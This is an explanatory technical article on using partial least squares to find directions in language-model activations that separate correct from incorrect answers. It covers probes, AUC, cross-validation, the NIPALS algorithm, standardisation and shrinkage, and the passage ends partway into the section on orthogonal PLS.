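# Partial least squares for finding correctness-related directions in model activations

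## Activations, correctness labels and the need to reduce dimensions

Partial least squares (PLS) is a statistical method for data with many measurements and one outcome per example. It replaces the measurements with a few new coordinates, chosen for their covariance with the outcome, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. Chemists have used PLS since the early 1980s. Researchers have since used it to look for differences between a large language model's internal states on correct and incorrect answers.

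Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven models, uses the example of a model that asserts "the capital of Australia is Sydney". Nothing in the wording reveals the error, but if the model's internal state does, a detector could find it there.

### One vector per answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B has 48. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes an update from that list and adds it to the list. This running sum is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. The model's architecture fixes the vector's length, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2, 3,584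 in Qwen2-7B and a little over 5,000 in Qwen2.5-14B.

A twelve-token answer in a 28-layer model yields 336 activations, and the researcher has to pick one. Researchers usually use the last token. In models of this kind, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. They choose the layer by trial. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested every second layer in models under 10 billion parameters and every fourth layer in larger ones. Early layers separated correct from incorrect cases poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers.

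The data form a table with one row per answer, one column per activation dimension, and a last column for the correctness label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

### Probes and AUC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from an activation while the model stays fixed. A linear probe uses a weighted sum as its score, s(h) = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w holds one weight per dimension and b is an offset. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score increases as h moves in that direction.

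Cho and colleagues choose w for their standard probe with logistic regression, which finds the weights whose scores best predict the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the difference of means, which computes w directly as the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. They prefer this simple rule because they want to know whether correctness corresponds to a direction in the activations, and a more flexible classifier might succeed even if it doesn't. A successful linear probe shows only that the information is available at that layer and doesn't show whether the model uses it.

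The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the probability that a random correct example scores above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" or scores that are probabilities.

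### Where the labels come from

One way to get correctness labels is to supply answers already marked correct or incorrect. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, includes both kinds of answer for each question. The researcher runs a question and a correct answer through the model, records the activation at the last token and labels it 1, then repeats this with an incorrect answer and labels it 0. These measurements are called teacher-forced because the model is given the answer and doesn't generate it. All the main results of Cho and colleagues are teacher-forced. Both members of a pair contain the same question, so they don't differ in topic or difficulty. However, the model might never have given either answer, and people who write wrong answers may word them differently from right ones.

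The alternative is to grade the model's own answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six models open-ended questions and compared each model's most probable answer with a reference answer. They avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess would be labelled correct, and chose moderately difficult datasets to get enough correct and incorrect answers. Short factual answers are easy to grade this way, but longer ones need a judge, often another model. Cho and colleagues point to evidence that the choice of judge can substantially change measured detection performance, which is partly why they leave free-form answers as an open problem.

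A teacher-forced label describes a piece of text, so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false whichever model processes it. A graded label describes a model's performance, and the same trivia question can be labelled 1 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0 for one with 8 billion. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also take the activation at the last token of the question, before any answer exists, so their probe predicts whether this model will answer correctly rather than detecting whether a statement is true.

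That prediction might rest mostly on how hard the question looks. To check this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers without the activations, using only numerical summaries of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for training, a logistic regression on those summaries slightly outperformed the activation direction. The activation direction did better on new sets of factual questions, by 5 to 18 AUC points on a set about cities, so question wording is not the whole explanation. The TriviaQA result is still a good reason not to treat "will answer correctly" and "this is true" as the same quantity. The word "confidence" can add to the confusion, because Cho and colleagues use it for the model's internal representation of correctness, not the probability that the model assigns to its output.

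### More dimensions than answers

Cho and colleagues train their probes on 640 to 1,280 labelled examples per dataset. Each example has between 768 and roughly 5,000 dimensions.

A linear probe in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the offset. Fitting n labels exactly means solving n linear equations in these d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the equations are linearly independent, they have a solution whatever the labels are. With 640 answers and 768 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit even random labels exactly.

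Doubling the data does not fix this. For random labels and points in general position, the probability that some linear rule separates the two classes perfectly is

2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. At 768 dimensions this probability is still practically 1 for 1,280 answers, and it falls to one half only at 1,538. At 5,000 dimensions the halfway point lies at about 10,000 answers.

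Even the difference of means, which is less flexible than a fitted probe, can appear to separate correct from incorrect examples when the data contain no signal. Suppose the data are pure noise, with 320 examples labelled correct, 320 labelled incorrect, and 768 independent dimensions of equal variance. Each class average differs slightly from zero in every dimension, and these differences accumulate until the two averages are about √(768 × 2/320) ≈ 2.2 standard deviations apart. Scoring the same 640 examples along the line between the averages gives an AUC of about 0.94. With 5,000 dimensions, the AUC is above 0.999. The effect is smaller in real activations, because their dimensions are strongly correlated and there are fewer independent directions, but the AUC is still inflated.

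### Held-out data and grouped cross-validation

The same direction would score an AUC of 0.5 on fresh noise, so a probe's AUC is informative only on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it. When labels are scarce, researchers usually rotate which examples are held out. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They then report the average AUC over the five tests.

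A random split can give misleading test results when several rows come from one question. If paraphrases of the same answer land in both the training and test sets, the probe can do well on the test rows because they resemble training rows. Pairs with opposite labels can lower the test result instead. An incorrect answer in the test set resembles its correct partner in the training set because both contain the same question, and this resemblance raises the incorrect answer's score. Grouped cross-validation removes both problems by keeping all rows from one question on the same side of the split. With five folds, TruthfulQA's 817 questions divide into about 654 for training and 163 for testing in each round.

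Every choice that depends on labels, including the choice of layer, must be made without the test labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions only for picking the layer. Cho and colleagues group their folds by question and fit PLS on the training folds only, because a projection fitted with the test labels inflates the score of any probe trained on its output.

### Reducing dimensions with and without the label

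Testing on held-out data shows when a direction fits the training labels only by chance, but it doesn't produce a better direction. To find one, the researcher has to limit the directions available to the probe. One approach is to reduce the dimensionality of the activations by projecting each one onto a few directions, say five, and fitting the probe to the resulting coordinates. A linear rule in five dimensions has only six adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit several hundred random labels perfectly.

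The usefulness of the reduction depends on which directions it keeps. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar method, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. It does not use the correctness labels. Much of the variation in a language model's activations may come from topic, length or phrasing, so PCA can discard a low-variance direction that separates correct from incorrect answers.

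PCA can discard a direction that predicts correctness if another direction has more variance. In a toy example with two axes and equally sized classes, axis A reflects topic and is unrelated to correctness, and activations have a standard deviation of 10 along it. Along axis B, the standard deviation within each class is 1 and the class means are 2 apart. The total variance is therefore 100 on A and 2 on B. PCA with one component keeps A, which gives an AUC of 0.5, and discards B, which would have given 0.92. PLS instead weights each axis by its covariance with the 0/1 correctness label. This covariance is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so with enough data PLS keeps B.

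This result depends on having enough data. In a finite sample, A will have some covariance with the label by chance, and A's large variance makes that covariance larger. With 100 labelled answers, the chance covariance is typically 0.5, as large as the true covariance on B; with 640 it is about 0.2. PLS therefore uses the labels, which PCA ignores, but variance still affects the directions it finds. Wold, Ruhe and colleagues (1984) warned in *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression* that variables with large variance receive larger weights, and recommended scaling all variables alike when nothing is known about their relative importance. Scaling equalises the variance of single columns but not of directions that combine many columns, as a topic direction in a language model probably does.

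Reducing dimensions is not always necessary. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the difference of means to full-length activations and got robust results from as few as 160 examples. With 2,560 examples, they matched the result from 48,540. If correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their averages, a simple rule like this may be enough to detect the difference without any projection, and PLS is worth using only if it offers something this rule doesn't.

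### Where PLS comes from

Partial least squares (PLS) grew out of economics and the social sciences. According to the *Commented Timeline* of PLS methods, the Swedish statistician Herman Wold and his group at Uppsala developed its precursors in the mid-1960s. The earliest of these computed principal components through repeated small least-squares regressions, which is where the "partial" in the name comes from. During the 1970s Wold turned the approach into a way to model relations among quantities that nobody can observe directly.

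His son Svante Wold, a chemist, and Harald Martens adapted it for regression. The founding paper is Wold, Martens and Wold (1983), *The multivariate calibration problem in chemistry solved by the PLS method*. Datasets in chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical data, had many more variables than samples, as activation datasets do. A spectrum can contain thousands of measurements, many of them nearly redundant, while the number of samples is modest.

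Wold and colleagues compared PLS with other regression methods by predicting the biological activity of 15 compounds from eight chemical descriptors. Ordinary least squares had the smallest squared error of all the methods on the compounds used to fit it, 0.61, but the largest on held-out compounds, 3.16. PLS with two components had a higher fitted error, 1.06, but a lower held-out error, 2.06. Regression on principal components had a held-out error of 2.56 with two components and needed three to reach a similar 2.12. Fifteen compounds are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the gap between fitted and held-out error is also a problem for probes.

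The outcome in that example was continuous. The 1984 paper ends by suggesting that the extra information in the outcome might also help PLS separate classes better than principal components do. Applied scientists used PLS this way well before there was much theory behind it. Barker and Rayens (2003) gave a formal explanation in *Partial least squares for discrimination* and concluded that PLS is preferable to PCA when the goal is to separate groups and some dimension reduction is needed. According to *Partial least squares discrimination with heterogeneous covariance structures*, Liu and Rayens later proved that PLS has a lower misclassification probability than PCA in the two-group case.

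*Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (2018) defines PLS discriminant analysis as the variant of PLS regression for a categorical outcome, such as a class label. With two classes, it differs only slightly from ordinary PLS regression. Cho and colleagues treat the labels 0 and 1 as numbers, run PLS regression on them, and pass the resulting coordinates to a separate classifier.

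## How partial least squares builds its projection

PLS builds its projection one component at a time. For each component, it finds the direction in activation space that has the largest covariance with the correctness label, gives every answer a coordinate along that direction, and subtracts the part of the activations that the coordinate explains. It then repeats these steps on the remainder.

### The algorithm for one label

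Let X be the table of training activations, with one row for each of n answers and one column for each of d dimensions, and let y be the column of correctness labels. The researcher first centres X and y by subtracting each column's training average from that column. If half the answers are correct, centring turns the labels 1 and 0 into 0.5 and −0.5. From here on, X and y are the centred versions.

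The product X'y, where the apostrophe marks a transpose, is a vector with one number per activation dimension. Each number is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's value on that dimension multiplied by its label. Dividing this sum by n gives the covariance between the dimension and the label.

The classic algorithm is NIPALS, short for nonlinear iterative partial least squares. With a single label, each component takes five steps:

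1. Compute the weight vector w = X'y / ‖X'y‖, where ‖X'y‖ is the length of X'y.
2. Compute the scores t = Xw.
3. Compute the loading p = X't / (t't).
4. Compute the label coefficient q = y't / (t't).
5. Replace X by X − tp' and return to step 1 for the next component.

The weight vector w is a unit vector in activation space. Its entry for a dimension is large and positive if correct answers tend to have higher values in that dimension, and large and negative if they tend to have lower values. The score vector t contains each answer's coordinate along w.

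The loading p also has one entry per dimension, and each entry is the slope of the best-fit line for predicting that dimension from the score. A dimension with zero weight in w can still have a large loading, because it may vary with the score without contributing to it. The coefficient q is the corresponding slope for predicting the label.

Step 5, called deflation, subtracts the table tp', which is the part of X that the straight lines in step 3 explain. This leaves every column with zero covariance with t. The next score is a weighted sum of these leftover columns, so it is uncorrelated with the first. The weight vectors are also at right angles to each other, because multiplying the deflated table by the old w gives zero.

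Some versions also replace y with y − tq, which doesn't change the weight vectors. The deflated X has zero covariance with t, so subtracting a multiple of t from y leaves X'y unchanged.

After K components, the predicted label is q1t1 + q2t2 + … + qKtK, plus the average label that centring removed. A researcher can use this sum directly as a probe, or discard the q values and train a separate classifier on the K scores, as Cho and colleagues do.

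Cho and colleagues run their experiments with scikit-learn, a Python library of machine-learning methods. The library's *Cross decomposition* user guide describes several related PLS methods that differ in how they deflate. PLSRegression subtracts from y only what the activation score explains, as above. PLSCanonical subtracts what y's own score explains. With a single label, that is all of y, so PLSCanonical can extract only one component. PLSRegression is therefore the class to use for a correctness label, and it allows as many components as there are answers or dimensions, whichever is smaller.

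The "iterative" in NIPALS refers to alternating between weights for X and weights for y until they stop changing, which is necessary only with several labels. With one label, the algorithm computes w in a single pass.

### Covariance rewards variance as well as correlation

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, define the first weight vector as the unit vector w that maximises the covariance between Xw and y. Step 1 computes this vector. The covariance is w'X'y divided by n, where w'X'y is the dot product of w with the fixed vector X'y. Among unit vectors, the one in the direction of X'y has the largest dot product. The length of w must be fixed because doubling w would otherwise double the covariance without changing the direction.

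Covariance is a product of three quantities:

cov(Xw, y) = corr(Xw, y) × sd(Xw) × sd(y).

The standard deviation of the label, sd(y), is the same for every w, so PLS maximises the product of the score's standard deviation and its correlation with the label. PCA maximises only the standard deviation, and ordinary least squares only the correlation.

Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated axes. Axis A has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.2 with the label. Axis B has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying standard deviation by correlation gives 2 for A and 1.8 for B, so the first weight vector combines the axes in the ratio 2 to 1.8, giving more weight to A even though B is the better predictor. The resulting score has a correlation of only 0.36 with the label, compared with 0.9 for B alone.

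That is a serious drawback, but the preference for variance has a purpose. With more dimensions than answers, least squares can fit even random labels perfectly, and such a fit tends to rely on directions along which the activations hardly vary. The first PLS component gives these directions little weight because their small standard deviation makes their covariance with the label small.

### The first weight vector is the difference of means

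For a 0/1 label, X'y has a simple form. Let n1 be the number of correct answers and n0 the number of incorrect ones, so n = n1 + n0. Let m1 be the average activation for correct answers and m0 the average for incorrect ones.

The average label is n1/n. After centring, a correct answer has the label 1 − n1/n = n0/n, and an incorrect answer has the label −n1/n. The activations of the correct answers add up to n1m1, and those of the incorrect answers add up to n0m0. Multiplying each sum by its label gives

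X'y = (n0/n) × n1m1 − (n1/n) × n0m0 = (n1n0/n) × (m1 − m0).

The factor n1n0/n is a single positive number, and it disappears when step 1 divides by the length. Hence

w1 = (m1 − m0) / ‖m1 − m0‖.

The first weight vector is the difference of means, rescaled to length 1. This holds for any mix of correct and incorrect answers, because the class sizes affect only the scalar multiplying the difference. It also holds for labels of +1 and −1, which double X'y.

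PLS with one component on unscaled activations is therefore the same probe as the difference of means that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use, and it has the same AUC on any test set. If PLS outperforms that probe, the gain must come from rescaling the activations, from later components, or from the classifier that uses the scores.

The code in scikit-learn's *sklearn/cross_decomposition/_pls.py* flips each weight vector, if necessary, so that its largest entry in absolute value is positive. This keeps results consistent across computers and solvers, but the rule doesn't use the label. If that entry of m1 − m0 is negative, the library returns m0 − m1 instead, and higher scores go with incorrect answers. A classifier trained on the scores corrects for this automatically. A researcher who reads the score directly as a measure of correctness, or adds the vector to a model's activations, has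 to check the sign of q, which shows which way the component points.

### Standardising the activations

Standardising divides each centred column of X by its standard deviation over the training answers, so every column has a standard deviation of 1. Each column's covariance with the label then depends only on its correlation with the label.

Standardising changes the first component. If column j has standard deviation sj, its entry in w1 becomes proportional to the column's difference of means divided by sj. The score multiplies this entry by the standardised value, which divides by sj again, so the first component weights each dimension of the original activations by its difference of means divided by its variance. If axes A and B above are columns of X, standardising changes the ratio of their entries in w1 from 2 : 1.8 to 0.2 : 0.9 and increases the score's correlation with the label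 from 0.36 to 0.92.

Standardising matters for language models because residual streams often contain a few dimensions with values far larger than the rest. For example, a dataset might have 640 answers, half of them correct, and 768 independent dimensions. In 767 of the dimensions, the standard deviation within each class is 1 and the class means differ by 0.1. The other has a standard deviation of 50 and no real connection with correctness.

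In a sample of this size, the class means of the large dimension typically differ by about 4 through chance alone (50 × √(2/320)). The vector of observed differences in the other 767 dimensions has a length of only about 3.5. The first weight vector therefore has its largest entry on the uninformative dimension, whose large values then dominate the score. With a chance difference of this size, the AUC on new answers is about 0.51. Standardising the dimensions first raises it to about 0.94.

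Without standardisation, a second component would recover the signal in this example, because deflation removes nearly all of the large dimension. The first component would still capture almost none of the signal, so a researcher who kept only that one would wrongly conclude that the activations contain almost no information about correctness.

Standardising also has drawbacks. It gives a column that barely varies as much influence as any other, even if its small fluctuations are noise. It makes the result depend on the axes used to describe activation space, too. If we rotate the whole space and refit, unscaled PLS finds the same directions, but standardised PLS generally doesn't, because it rescales different columns.

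According to its reference page, scikit-learn's *PLSRegression* scales both X and y by default (`scale=True`). Scaling y multiplies X'y by a constant, which changes q but not the weight vectors. Scaling X does change the weight vectors, so the first one matches the raw difference of means only if the user sets `scale=False`.

Cho and colleagues standardise the activations before they fit PLS. If PLSRegression rescaled them again, it would multiply all columns by practically the same factor, so the directions would be the same with or without this second rescaling. Their first component is the difference of means in the standardised activations, so part of any advantage over a difference of means in the raw residual stream may come from standardising rather than from extra components.

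### Computing scores for new activations

The first component's score for a new activation x is the dot product of w1 with x, after centring x with the training averages and rescaling it if the training data were rescaled. The second weight vector does not apply to x in the same way, because step 1 computed it from the deflated table.

One solution is to deflate the new activation as well. Its first score is t1 = x·w1, the leftover activation is x − t1p1, and its second score is the dot product of this leftover with w2:

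t2 = x·w2 − (x·w1)(p1·w2) = x·[w2 − (p1·w2)w1].

The vector in square brackets, r2, gives the second score directly from the original activation. It equals w2 only if p1·w2 is zero.

The general formula collects the weight vectors as the columns of a matrix W and the loadings as the columns of P. The vectors for scoring new data are the columns of

R = W(P'W)⁻¹.

To see why, we can write the training activations as X = TP' + E, where the columns of T are the scores and E is what remains after K deflations. E times any weight vector is zero, so XW = TP'W. Multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of P'W gives XR = T. The scikit-learn user guide derives the same formula in different notation.

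The library stores R as `x_rotations_`, although R is not usually a geometric rotation. Calling `transform` on new activations subtracts the training means, divides by the training standard deviations if `scale` is on, multiplies by R, and returns the scores. Multiplying raw activations by `x_rotations_` directly skips the centering and scaling and, with the default setting, gives wrong scores.

| Object | Length | Meaning | Name in scikit-learn |
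|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector w | d | Direction of largest covariance with the label in the current, deflated table | `x_weights_` |
| Score t | n | Each answer's coordinate on the component | `x_scores_` |
| Loading p | d | Change in each dimension per unit of score | `x_loadings_` |
| Label coefficient q | 1 | Change in the label per unit of score | `y_loadings_` |
| Column r of R | d | Weights that give the score from the original, undeflated activation | `x_rotations_` |

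SIMPLS, an alternative to NIPALS that de Jong published in 1993, computes the columns of R without deflating X. With a single label, the two algorithms give the same scores up to scale.

Papers often don't distinguish W from R. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) fit PLS to activations to predict numbers in a model's answers, such as a person's year of birth. They use scikit-learn's NIPALS but summarise the scores as T = XW. This is exact for one component, but for several it holds only if W means the matrix labelled R in the table above.

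The choice between W and R doesn't affect the predictions of some classifiers. W and R span the same subspace, so XW and XR contain the same information in different coordinates. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki point out that the predictions of ordinary least squares stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates. The same is true of unpenalised logistic regression.

The centroid rule assigns an example to the class whose average is nearer. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change distances, but stretching or slanting them can change which average is nearer. Cho and colleagues use this rule inside the PLS subspace, so the choice of coordinates can affect a result like theirs.

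An intervention that adds w1 to an activation raises its first score by 1 but can also change later scores. Adding the loading p1 instead raises the first score by 1 and leaves the other extracted scores unchanged, because P'R is the identity matrix.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each activation has only two dimensions, x1 and x2, and half the answers are correct. Correct answers are labeled +1 and have mean (1, 0), while incorrect answers are labeled −1 and have mean (−1, 0). Within each class, x1 and x2 are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The calculation uses these exact means and covariances, so there is no sampling error, and the features are not scaled.

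The first feature has covariance 1 with the label and the second has covariance 0, so the first weight vector is w1 = (1, 0), the normalised difference of means. The first score is t1 = x1.

The loading uses the variance over both classes together. For x1 this is 2, made up of 1 within the classes and 1 from the gap between their means. The covariance between x1 and x2 is still 0.8. The loading is therefore p1 = (2/2, 0.8/2) = (1, 0.4), and the label coefficient is q1 = 1/2. Although x2 has no weight in the first component, it increases by 0.4 on average for each unit increase in the score.

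Deflation turns x1 into 0 and x2 into x2 − 0.4x1. The new second feature has a covariance of 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.4 with the label, so w2 = (0, −1). The second score is

t2 = −(x2 − 0.4x1) = 0.4x1 − x2.

The formula for R gives the same answer. Since p1·w2 = −0.4, the second column of R is w2 + 0.4w1 = (0.4, −1). Scikit-learn's sign rule would change w2 to (0, 1) and reverse the sign of t2.

The second score has variance 0.68 and a covariance of 0.4 with the label, so q2 = 0.4/0.68 ≈ 0.588. The predicted label is

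0.5t1 + 0.588t2 ≈ 0.735x1 − 0.588x2,

which is proportional to x1 − 0.8x2. No linear rule separates these classes better. It is also the rule given by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix.

The AUC of any linear score can be calculated from the gap between its class means and its standard deviation within a class. The difference between the scores of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one is normally distributed, with a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation √2 times the within-class value. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, or Φ(gap / (√2 × sd)), where sd is the within-class standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

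| Rule | Score, up to a constant factor | Gap | Within-class sd | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | x1 | 2 | 1 | 0.921 |
| Centroid rule on Xw1 and Xw2 | x1 | 2 | 1 | 0.921 |
| Centroid rule on t1 and t2 | 1.16x1 − 0.4x2 | 2.32 | 0.874 | 0.970 |
| Best linear rule on both components | x1 − 0.8x2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.991 |

The second component raises the AUC from 0.921 to as much as 0.991, even though both classes have the same mean along w2. The feature x2 doesn't predict correctness by itself, but it predicts part of the noise in x1. For example, x1 might reflect both correctness and answer length, while x2 reflects only length. Subtracting 0.8x2 from x1 removes the shared noise and cuts the within-class variance from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the class means stays at 2. A researcher who plotted the activations along w2 and saw no difference between the class means might discard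 the second component and lose this improvement.

The centroid rule gives different results in the two coordinate systems. In the coordinates Xw1 and Xw2, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both means have the same second coordinate, so the rule ignores it. In the scores, the class means are (1, 0.4) and (−1, −0.4), so the rule uses both coordinates. The AUC figures come from ranking answers by the difference between their squared distances to the two means, which is a linear score. Cho and colleagues use unsquared distances, which give the same boundary but can order answers slightly differently away from it.

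Even with the correct scores, the centroid rule falls short of 0.991 because it gives a unit of t1 and a unit of t2 equal weight. Standardising x1 and x2 before fitting does not change w1 or w2 here, but it shrinks t1 relative to t2 and raises the centroid rule from 0.970 to 0.988. Dividing each score by its own overall standard deviation raises it to 0.991, because the centroid rule then ranks answers exactly as the PLS regression prediction does. The scores that `transform` returns do not have equal variances, so a comparison between the centroid rule and a trained probe depends partly on whether the researcher rescales the scores first.

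## What the components after the first contribute

On unscaled activations, the first PLS component is the difference of means, so the main reason to use PLS is the later components. Correct and incorrect training answers have the same average activation along each later weight vector, but the later components still improve predictions by removing noise from the first.

### Later weight vectors are orthogonal to the difference of means

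Take any component with weight vector w, score t = Xw and loading p, where X is the table at that step. Deflation produces X* = X − tp'. Multiplying by w gives

X*w = Xw − t(p'w) = t − t = 0,

because p'w = t'Xw / (t't) = 1.

The next deflation, with score s, turns X* into (I − ss'/(s's))X*. Multiplying this table or any later one by w still gives zero. The weight vector v of a later table Z is proportional to Z'y, so v'w is proportional to y'Zw = 0. Every weight vector is therefore at right angles to all earlier ones.

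The first weight vector is proportional to X'y, and so to the difference between the class means in the training data, m1 − m0. Every later weight vector v is orthogonal to the first, so v·(m1 − m0) = 0 and the two classes have equal training means along v. On new answers the means can differ a little, because the training means contain sampling error.

The second PLS score is t2 = Xw2 − (p1·w2)t1. Its average differs between correct and incorrect answers, but the whole difference comes from the t1 term, because Xw2 has the same average in both classes. If the classes separate on a plot of the second score, this doesn't show that they differ in a second direction.

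### Cancelling noise in the first component

Deflating X once and multiplying by y gives X'y − p1(t1'y). Since t1'y equals the length of X'y, this simplifies to

w2 = (w1 − p1) / ‖w1 − p1‖.

The loading p1 describes how each activation dimension changes with the first score. Because p1'w1 = 1, the part of p1 along w1 is w1 itself, so w1 − p1 is the rest of p1 with its sign reversed. Since w2 points along w1 − p1, it is the direction orthogonal to w1 whose coordinate has the most negative covariance with the first score.

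The class means are equal along w2, so this covariance must come from variation within the classes that affects both coordinates, not from correctness. Adding a suitable multiple of the second coordinate to the first cancels some of this shared variation, as in the two-feature example above, and leaves the gap between the class means unchanged. Statisticians call a variable that helps in this way a suppressor.

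If p1 equals w1, there is no shared noise to cancel, and PLS stops after one component. This happens when w1 is a principal axis, one of the directions that PCA finds.

Krämer proves in *On the shrinkage behavior of partial least squares regression* that W'X'XW has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and right next to it. In the training data, the coordinate Xw3 can therefore be correlated only with its neighbours, Xw2 and Xw4. Each coordinate after the first removes noise from the one before it.

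### From the difference of means to least squares

The loading p1 is a multiple of X'Xw1, so w2 is a combination of X'y and (X'X)X'y. Each later component brings in one more multiplication by X'X. After K steps, the weight vectors span the same space as

X'y, (X'X)X'y, …, (X'X)^(K−1)X'y.

Mathematicians call this a Krylov subspace. Krämer, following the statistician Inge Helland, defines PLS regression as the least-squares fit whose coefficient vector must lie in this subspace. With K = 1, the coefficient vector must be a multiple of the difference of means. Each further component enlarges the subspace, so the squared error on the training labels can only fall or stay the same. Eventually the subspace contains the ordinary least-squares solution, and further components don't change the fit.

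To do this, PLS needs one component for each distinct variance among the principal axes along which the class means differ. In real activations, practically every axis has its own variance and at least a chance difference in means, so a dataset with 640 answers and 768 dimensions would typically need 639 components. With that many, PLS reproduces every training label exactly.

*PLS* (2014), an analysis of the method using orthogonal polynomials, credits Phatak and de Hoog with showing that PLS produces the same sequence of solutions as conjugate gradients. Conjugate gradients solves large systems of linear equations by successive approximation, so choosing K, the number of components, amounts to deciding when to stop. According to *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026), the least-squares solution at the end of the sequence is a poor estimator in high dimensions, and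 the error of PLS does not keep falling as K increases.

### The centroid rule and LDA

Brereton and Lloyd (2014) show in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis: taking the magic away* that, for two classes of equal size, PLS classification with one component gives the same results as assigning each example to the nearer class mean, and with all nonzero components it gives the same results as LDA.

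The LDA result may seem odd, because least squares uses the covariance matrix of all answers together, while LDA uses the covariance within classes. Write g for m1 − m0, C for the overall covariance matrix and V for the within-class one. The two differ only by the contribution of the class means, so C = V + kgg' for some positive number k. If v = V⁻¹g is the LDA direction, then

Cv = g + kg(g'v) = (1 + kg'v)g.

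C⁻¹g is therefore a multiple of v, and the two methods find the same direction.

That argument works for any class sizes, but the class sizes do affect the decision boundary. A PLS classifier usually predicts "correct" when the predicted label exceeds 0.5, and with equal classes this boundary is halfway between the class means. If 80% of the answers are correct, the boundary shifts towards the mean of the incorrect answers, and the classifier labels more answers as correct. The shift does not change the direction or the AUC.

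When there are more dimensions than answers, V has no inverse, so ordinary LDA is undefined. In that case, using every component fits the training labels exactly, as described above.

Brereton and Lloyd conclude that PLS has no significant advantage over traditional procedures for classification and call it "an algorithm full of dangers". They still see a role for its weights and loadings in exploring what separates the classes.

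Their result covers the centroid rule on a single component or on the full data, but Cho and colleagues apply the rule to several PLS coordinates. As in the two-feature example, extra components can change the rule's boundary on the PLS scores but not on XW.

### PLS as shrinkage

Between the two endpoints, PLS can be easier to understand one principal axis at a time. Least squares gives each axis a weight equal to the axis's covariance with the label divided by its variance. PLS multiplies that weight by a shrinkage factor. Krämer derives the factor for an axis with variance λ:

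f(λ) = 1 − (1 − λ/μ1)(1 − λ/μ2) … (1 − λ/μK),

where μ1, …, μK are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of XW. With one component, μ1 is the variance of the first score, so f(λ) = λ/μ1. An axis with twice the variance of the first score gets twice its least-squares weight, and an axis with a tenth of that variance gets a tenth.

Suppose activations have three principal axes with variances of 10, 4 and 1. The classes are the same size, their means differ by 1 along every axis, and the activations are normally distributed within each class. The table gives the shrinkage factors and the AUC, calculated from the exact means and covariances.

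| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the axis with variance 10 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Factor on the axis with variance 4 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Factor on the axis with variance 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The difference of means weights all three axes equally, although the classes overlap much less on the axis with variance 1. Adding the second component shifts weight towards that axis, and adding the third gives the least-squares solution.

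With real data, the third component might not be worth adding. In the standard regression model that Krämer uses, the sampling variance of the least-squares weight on each axis is inversely proportional to the variance along that axis, so the weight on the axis with variance 1 has ten times the sampling variance of the weight on the axis with variance 10. Activations have hundreds of axes with much smaller variances, and PLS with a few components keeps the weights on them small.

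Some of the factors exceed 1, unlike those of ridge regression, which penalises large weights and uses factors of λ/(λ + c) for a constant c > 0. Krämer shows that a factor above 1 adds both bias and variance when the factors are fixed in advance, but this argument doesn't apply to PLS because it computes its factors from the labels. Even with factors above 1, the PLS coefficient vector is never longer than the least-squares one, and it never gets shorter as K increases.

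Krämer tested whether the large factors do harm in practice by capping them at 1 in three simulations and one real dataset, a job-satisfaction survey of 34 departments. Capping usually helped, but only slightly. In the survey, it lowered the cross-validation error with two components from 0.2747 to 0.2698.

### Orthogonal PLS

Orthogonal PLS (O-PLS) separates the noise-cancelling part of the model from the predictive part. Trygg and Wold (2002) introduced it in *Orthogonal projections to latent structures (O‐PLS)* to remove variation in X that is uncorrelated with the outcome before fitting the final model.

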